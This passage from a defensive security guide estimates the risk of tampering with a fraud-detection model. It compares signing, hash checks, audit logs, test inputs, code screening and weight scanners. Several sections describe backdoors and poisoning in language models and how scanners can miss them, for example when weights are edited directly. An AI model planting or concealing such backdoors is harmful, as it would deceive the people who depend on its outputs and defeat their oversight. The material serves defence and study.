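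On an OR branch, simple addition would count a year twice if two paths succeeded in it. The usual method is to work out the chance that every path fails and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one path succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the fraud company, this is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.988, or about 0.080, which is roughly one year in 12.

These figures assume that every intruder who could change the model would do so. If only one in ten did, the total would be about 0.008, or one year in 125. Dividing the figures for all three paths by ten leaves their order the same, so the company can compare defences without knowing what share of intruders would change the model. This works only if that share is the same on each path, and it may not be. An intruder who has taken over a release job probably wants to change what it releases, whereas one with a stolen token may be looking for card data.

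### How firm the ranking is

The tree ranks the stolen account well above the release job, at 0.05 against 0.02. If the company halves its estimate for the stolen account and doubles the one for the release job, the values become 0.025 and 0.04, and the order reverses. Errors of that size are quite likely when the inputs are guesses. The total barely changes, from 0.080 to 0.075, but the order determines which path the company closes first.

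Some of the inputs are estimates of facts that nobody has looked up. A changed file on a host's disk survives the next start only if the start-up script doesn't download a fresh copy. The estimate of 0.40 reflects uncertainty about what the script does, and an engineer who reads it can probably replace the figure with something close to 0 or 1. At 1, the host path would rise to 0.03 and overtake the release job. A data scientist can also try to overwrite an approved test model to see whether the registry allows it. Checks like these take little effort and should come before any spending on defences.

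Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. Strictly, the second number on an AND branch should be the chance of that step given that the earlier one has succeeded. Suppose half of the data scientists can overwrite approved versions, but they are the senior ones, whose accounts attackers try hardest to steal. The chance that a stolen token can overwrite the file might then be 0.80, which raises the path's probability from 0.05 to 0.08. If the company didn't know how the two steps were related, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

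OR branches are much less sensitive to dependence when the probabilities are small. The total must lie between 0.05, the probability of the likeliest path, and 0.082, the sum of all three, however the paths are related. A team worried about dependence should therefore look mainly at the steps within each path, and also at defences that would fail together. If one operations engineer can both unlock registry versions and switch off the hosts' checks, a single stolen password defeats both defences, and multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look far stronger than it is.

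Attackers also react to defences, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a registry rule stops 90% of intruders on the stolen-account path. The path falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the total to 0.037. But if one in five of the stopped intruders finds another way to change the model, that adds 0.045 × 0.2 = 0.009, bringing the total to about 0.046. The rule is still worth having, but it reduces the total by about a fifth less than calculated from the tree. A gang that specifically wants this company's fraud model will switch more often than a thief who tries the same method on a thousand companies.

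### What each defence does

The company can try to stop a changed file from loading, detect one that has loaded, or check a file for harm before anyone approves it.

| Defence | What it stops or reveals | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Write restrictions and unchangeable versions | Overwriting of an approved file | An administrator's account, or a flaw in the store |
| Hash check at load | A file that differs from the recorded one | Write access to the recorded hash |
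| Signature check at load | A file that the key holder did not sign | Control of the signer or of the program that checks |
| Audit log | Which account changed a file, and when | Shared or stolen accounts, or deletion of the log |
| Fixed test inputs | Changed answers from the running model | A change that leaves those answers alone |
| Run-time screening | Harmful code in the file | Changed weights, or code that waits |
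| Weight scanner | Some backdoors in language models | Other kinds of backdoor and model |

### Write restrictions and hashes

With unchangeable versions, a saved version in the registry can't be altered, and any correction has to be a new version with its own number and approval. An intruder with a data scientist's token can no longer replace version 8 but can still add a version 9, so the rule helps only if somebody else has to approve the new version. An administrator may be able to switch the rule off, and a flaw like the one in MLflow's upload route could bypass it, so the calculation below includes a small chance of overwriting.

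A hash check is meant to detect a changed file at load time, not to prevent the change. Its strength depends on where the company keeps the expected hash. Writing it into the serving program, as in Embrace the Red's sample code for Husky AI, would be fairly strong for the fraud company, because a data scientist's token gives no access to that program. It would also be inconvenient, because every new model would need a new release of the program. Storing the hash beside the model in the registry avoids this, but an attacker with the same stolen token might be able to change both. The approval record is a better place if data scientists cannot edit it.

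The program also has to hash exactly what it loads. If it opens the file once to compute the hash and again to load the model, someone with write access could swap the file in between. Reading the file into memory once and using that copy for both steps prevents this.

### Signatures

A digital signature removes the need to store the expected value safely. The signer signs the file with a private key, and the hosts check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. The company can therefore leave the signature next to the model in the bucket, because an intruder who changes the file cannot make a valid signature without the private key. Somebody who controls a host can still replace the public key or remove the check.

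Developers no longer have to design such a scheme themselves, because the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a common specification called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac (2025), a Google engineer who chairs the project, invited developers to try it in June 2025. According to OpenSSF, the accompanying software can sign models of any format or size, with ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates or the signing service Sigstore. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software first writes a manifest listing the path and hash of every file in the model's directory. One signature can therefore cover a classifier along with its label list and settings, even when these are in separate files.

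With Sigstore, the signer does not have to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training program obtains a certificate tied to its own identity or the developer's, valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so a company that monitors the log can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

Suppliers have begun to adopt this method. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used it to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that contributed to the specification, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, classes the software as alpha, an early stage of development. A supplier's signature protects only customers whose programs check it.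 For the fraud company, which trains its own model, the harder decision is who should sign.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) make the training platform, rather than the developer, responsible for hashing the inputs and outputs of training and signing a record of them. Developers submit data and settings to the prototype, which trains the model, but they cannot run their own code on its machines. Only the platform can write to the file store, and anyone with the record can have the platform recheck every stored file. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

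The scheme limits flexibility, because the prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen signing key would undermine the scheme, and the prototype uses a single key for everything. They recommend storing the key in special hardware and replacing it regularly. They evaluated security by reasoning through classes of attack and the defences against each, which is weaker evidence than an attempt to break in would be.

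Another weakness of a signature from the training platform is that it proves where a model came from but not that anyone approved it for deployment. If the fraud company trained ten candidates and rejected nine, all ten would have valid signatures, and an intruder could put the worst of them into production. An intruder could also deploy an old version, because its signature would still be valid. The hosts therefore need a statement that names the version approved for current use, signed by whoever approves it.

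### Audit logs

None of these checks identifies the intruder, so the company also needs a log. Embrace the Red set one up for Husky AI with auditd, a standard Linux tool. Copying the model file as a test produced an entry with the time, the command and the account. The log recorded reads as well as writes, so it could also help to reveal theft.

The account in the test entry had the generic name "ubuntu". If several administrators shared it, the log would not show which of them had copied the file. Separate accounts solve this for honest staff, but when an intruder uses a stolen token, the entry contains the name of the data scientist it belongs to. Investigators then have to compare the entry with login times and other records.

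Embrace the Red advises sending log entries quickly to another machine, because an intruder may delete or alter them, and suggests notifications for important files. A log alone prevents nothing and may go unread until customers complain. With notifications, the fraud company could learn within minutes that somebody had written to the bucket on a day with no release. It would get no such warning if a compromised release job altered the file during an ordinary release.

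### Fixed test inputs

Embrace the Red also suggests automated tests that regularly send the same pictures to the live service and check that the scores have not changed. How well these tests work depends on which inputs the operator chooses.

Le Merrer and Trédan compared several ways of choosing them for image classifiers. The owner records the original model's label for each test input and later looks for any that differ. If each input has a probability p of changing its label after tampering, and the inputs behave independently, the chance that s inputs reveal the change is

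1 − (1 − p)^s

This is the formula for an OR branch again, now working for the defender, who needs only one input to change.

One test used a published attack that plants a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack lowered accuracy only from 93.97% to 93.40%. The second column below gives the measurements, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Test inputs | Share whose label changed | Chance that ten reveal the attack | Inputs needed for a 99% chance |
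|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 5.2% | 42% | 86 |
| Images of random black and white dots | 45.6% | 99.8% | 8 |

Images of random dots detect tampering better than realistic images, probably because an attacker tries to preserve the model's answers to realistic images but has no reason to do so for meaningless ones. Two other methods select or construct images whose labels are easily changed. On one network, images built to lie close to the border between two classes changed label up to 86% of the time. Across four other kinds of change to the weights, ordinary test images changed label less than 2% of the time, and testing with 100 of them sometimes detected no change.

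A very small change to a model can go undetected even in tests that use images selected because small changes to the weights alter their labels. Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below 0.004 to zero in one network, which changed its accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. Neither images selected this way nor ordinary test images revealed the change.

Unlike the owners in that study, who saw only labels, the fraud company can read its own model's scores. Lowering the last bias by 1 would shift nearly all of them, so a single test payment would be enough to notice the change. A well-made backdoor is much harder to catch, because it may leave the score of every payment without the trigger exactly the same. The company should also keep its test payments secret, since an attacker who knew them could check the altered model against them first.

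### Screening files for harmful code

ModelShield runs before deployment, although Ali and Case (2026) call it run-time detection in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. The tool loads a downloaded model in an isolated process, feeds it made-up inputs, and records the process's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. It then compares these calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data of a similar size to an outside address.

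Ali and Case tested it on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones, along with tools that inspect files without running them.

| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |

ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Another five needed software packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once these were installed. The remaining misses included attacks written for Windows, files that failed to run properly and one file that contained no attack. Inspection is still better than ModelShield at finding code that has not yet done anything, and Ali and Case recommend using both.

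ModelShield also found 41 malicious models among 145,000 on public sites. One, disguised as a language model, opened a remote connection for its author and was downloaded 108 times in three days. Ali and Case report that the other tools caught between 29% and 93% of the 41, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all of them. A fairer check started from the models that the other tools flagged among 10,000. Eight of the flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

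Code that runs only on a particular date or input may not run during the test. More importantly for the fraud company, a model with a lowered bias or a backdoor in its weights makes the same system calls as the original, so ModelShield would probably not detect the change. The company could use such a tool on models from outside, but it would have little need for one on its own model if it stored that model in a format that cannot hold code.

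### Scanning weights for backdoors

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in the weights themselves. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a language model tends to memorise the examples that taught it a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. In a model with a backdoor, these often include training examples that contain the trigger.
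2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary requests and measures three effects: whether the model processes the piece almost separately from the request, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and whether the output differs from normal.
4. It ranks the pieces as possible triggers.

Part of a trigger can often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

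According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review of threats to AI agents, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same text, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A test on so few clean models can't rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, where the output varies.

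Microsoft describes the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model files, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and has been tried only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor comes from training on poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus, gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner's first step might find nothing.

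Memorisation may be unreliable even after ordinary training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This weakens the assumption behind the first step, although the test did not run the complete scanner, which varies its settings and opens with the marker.

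*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison of about 800 language models that contain backdoors. Some act as two-class classifiers and label a harmful message "safe" when the trigger appears, which resembles the fraud case. The researchers assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradual adjustment never found the real one. Trying every entry on a list of about 24,000 tokens, to which the researchers had added the real trigger, did identify it wherever the backdoor worked well. This shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but a defender may never think to try a phrase several words long.

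Payments raise the same difficulty. If the trigger were a single amount below £1,000, the fraud company could quickly score a payment at each of the 99,999 possible amounts. If the trigger also required one of 10,000 shops, there would be about a billion combinations, and adding the time of day to the minute would bring the total to more than a trillion. None of these scanners examines a model trained on payment records, and the company would be unwise to rely on one.

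### Recalculating the tree

Defences that act before or during loading change the probabilities in the tree. If unchangeable registry versions cut the chance that a stolen token can overwrite the approved file from 0.50 to 0.05, the probability of the stolen-account path becomes 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the total falls from 0.080 to about 0.037.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the registry unchanged, but has the release job sign each model and the hosts check the signature. If one in 20 changed files still gets through on the stolen-account path, that path falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. An intruder who controls a host can often disable the check, so the host path only halves, to 0.006. The release-job path stays at 0.02, because anyone who controls the job also controls the signature. The total is about 0.028, and roughly 70% of it comes from the release job.

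The total falls to 0.028 only if the release job checks the file against a hash that was recorded at approval and stored where data scientists cannot change it. Without that check, an intruder can change the file in the registry before the job fetches it, and the job will give the altered model a genuine signature. The stolen-account path then stays at 0.05 and the total is 0.075, hardly better than with no signature.

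The company could also have the person who approves a model sign it with a key that the release job never holds. If this check also misses one changed file in 20, the release-job path falls to 0.001. The key becomes a new target, so the tree needs another path, which the company might put at 0.005.

| Design | Stolen account | Release job | Host takeover | Signing key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
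| No further defence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.012 | – | 0.080 |
| Release job signs whatever it fetches | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.006 | – | 0.075 |
| Unchangeable registry versions | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.012 | – | 0.037 |
| Release job checks the approved hash, then signs | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.006 | – | 0.028 |
| Approver signs | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The company should also consider how much work each defence takes when deciding which to build first. Unchangeable versions may need only a change of settings, and they remove more than half of the total. After that, adding signatures by the release job, with the hash comparison, would lower the total from 0.037 to about 0.026. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the job's script might instead halve the release-job path, lowering the total to 0.027. These results are practically the same, and the review rule is probably much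 less work. A company that ranked its paths once and worked down the list would miss this, because each defence changes how much the next one lowers the total.

Signing by the approver is a larger project, but its benefit depends less on the guesses. Halving the stolen-account estimate and doubling the release-job estimate leaves its total at about 0.014 but raises the total for signing by the release job to 0.047. If the company cannot tell which path is more likely, a defence that covers both is the safer choice.

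Audit logs and test payments are not in the table because they act after a changed model has loaded, reducing the damage it does. Suppose an altered model costs the company £200,000 a day and normally goes unnoticed for 50 days, a loss of £10 million. Daily test payments might catch half of all changes, mostly crude ones, after one day. The average loss would then be about £5.1 million.

| Design | Chance per year | Average loss if it happens | Average loss per year |
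|---|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 0.080 | £10 million | £800,000 |
| Daily test payments | 0.080 | £5.1 million | £410,000 |
| Release job checks the approved hash, then signs | 0.028 | £10 million | £280,000 |
| Both | 0.028 | £5.1 million | £140,000 |

The amounts in pounds are too high if few intruders would target the model, but their proportions stay the same. Test payments cut the average loss almost in half without closing any path, so a team that looked only at the tree would have missed this benefit. Test payments also cover attacks that the tree leaves out, such as changes in a host's memory.

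### Recording residual risk

Whatever remains after the chosen defences is the residual risk, and somebody with authority over the fraud model has to accept it or pay to reduce it further. "Mitigated by signing" is a poor entry for the register. It suggests that the threat has gone, when most of what remains has moved to the release job. A useful entry describes the attack that would still work:

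- **What remains:** an intruder who controls the release job can sign a changed model, and every host will accept it.
- **Estimate:** 0.02 a year if every such intruder tries, based on the security engineer's guess.
- **What would reveal it:** daily test payments, for crude changes only. Nothing in place would reveal a quiet backdoor.
- **Accepted by:** the head of payments, until the next yearly review.
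- **Review sooner if:** the release job moves to another machine, or an intruder gets into any system that can edit its script.

The entry should keep the estimate separate from the evidence for it, so that a later reader can replace the estimate without redoing the analysis. The register should also include facts that nobody has checked. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm where a downloaded model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. The fraud company could likewise record its start-up script as an open risk until somebody reads it.
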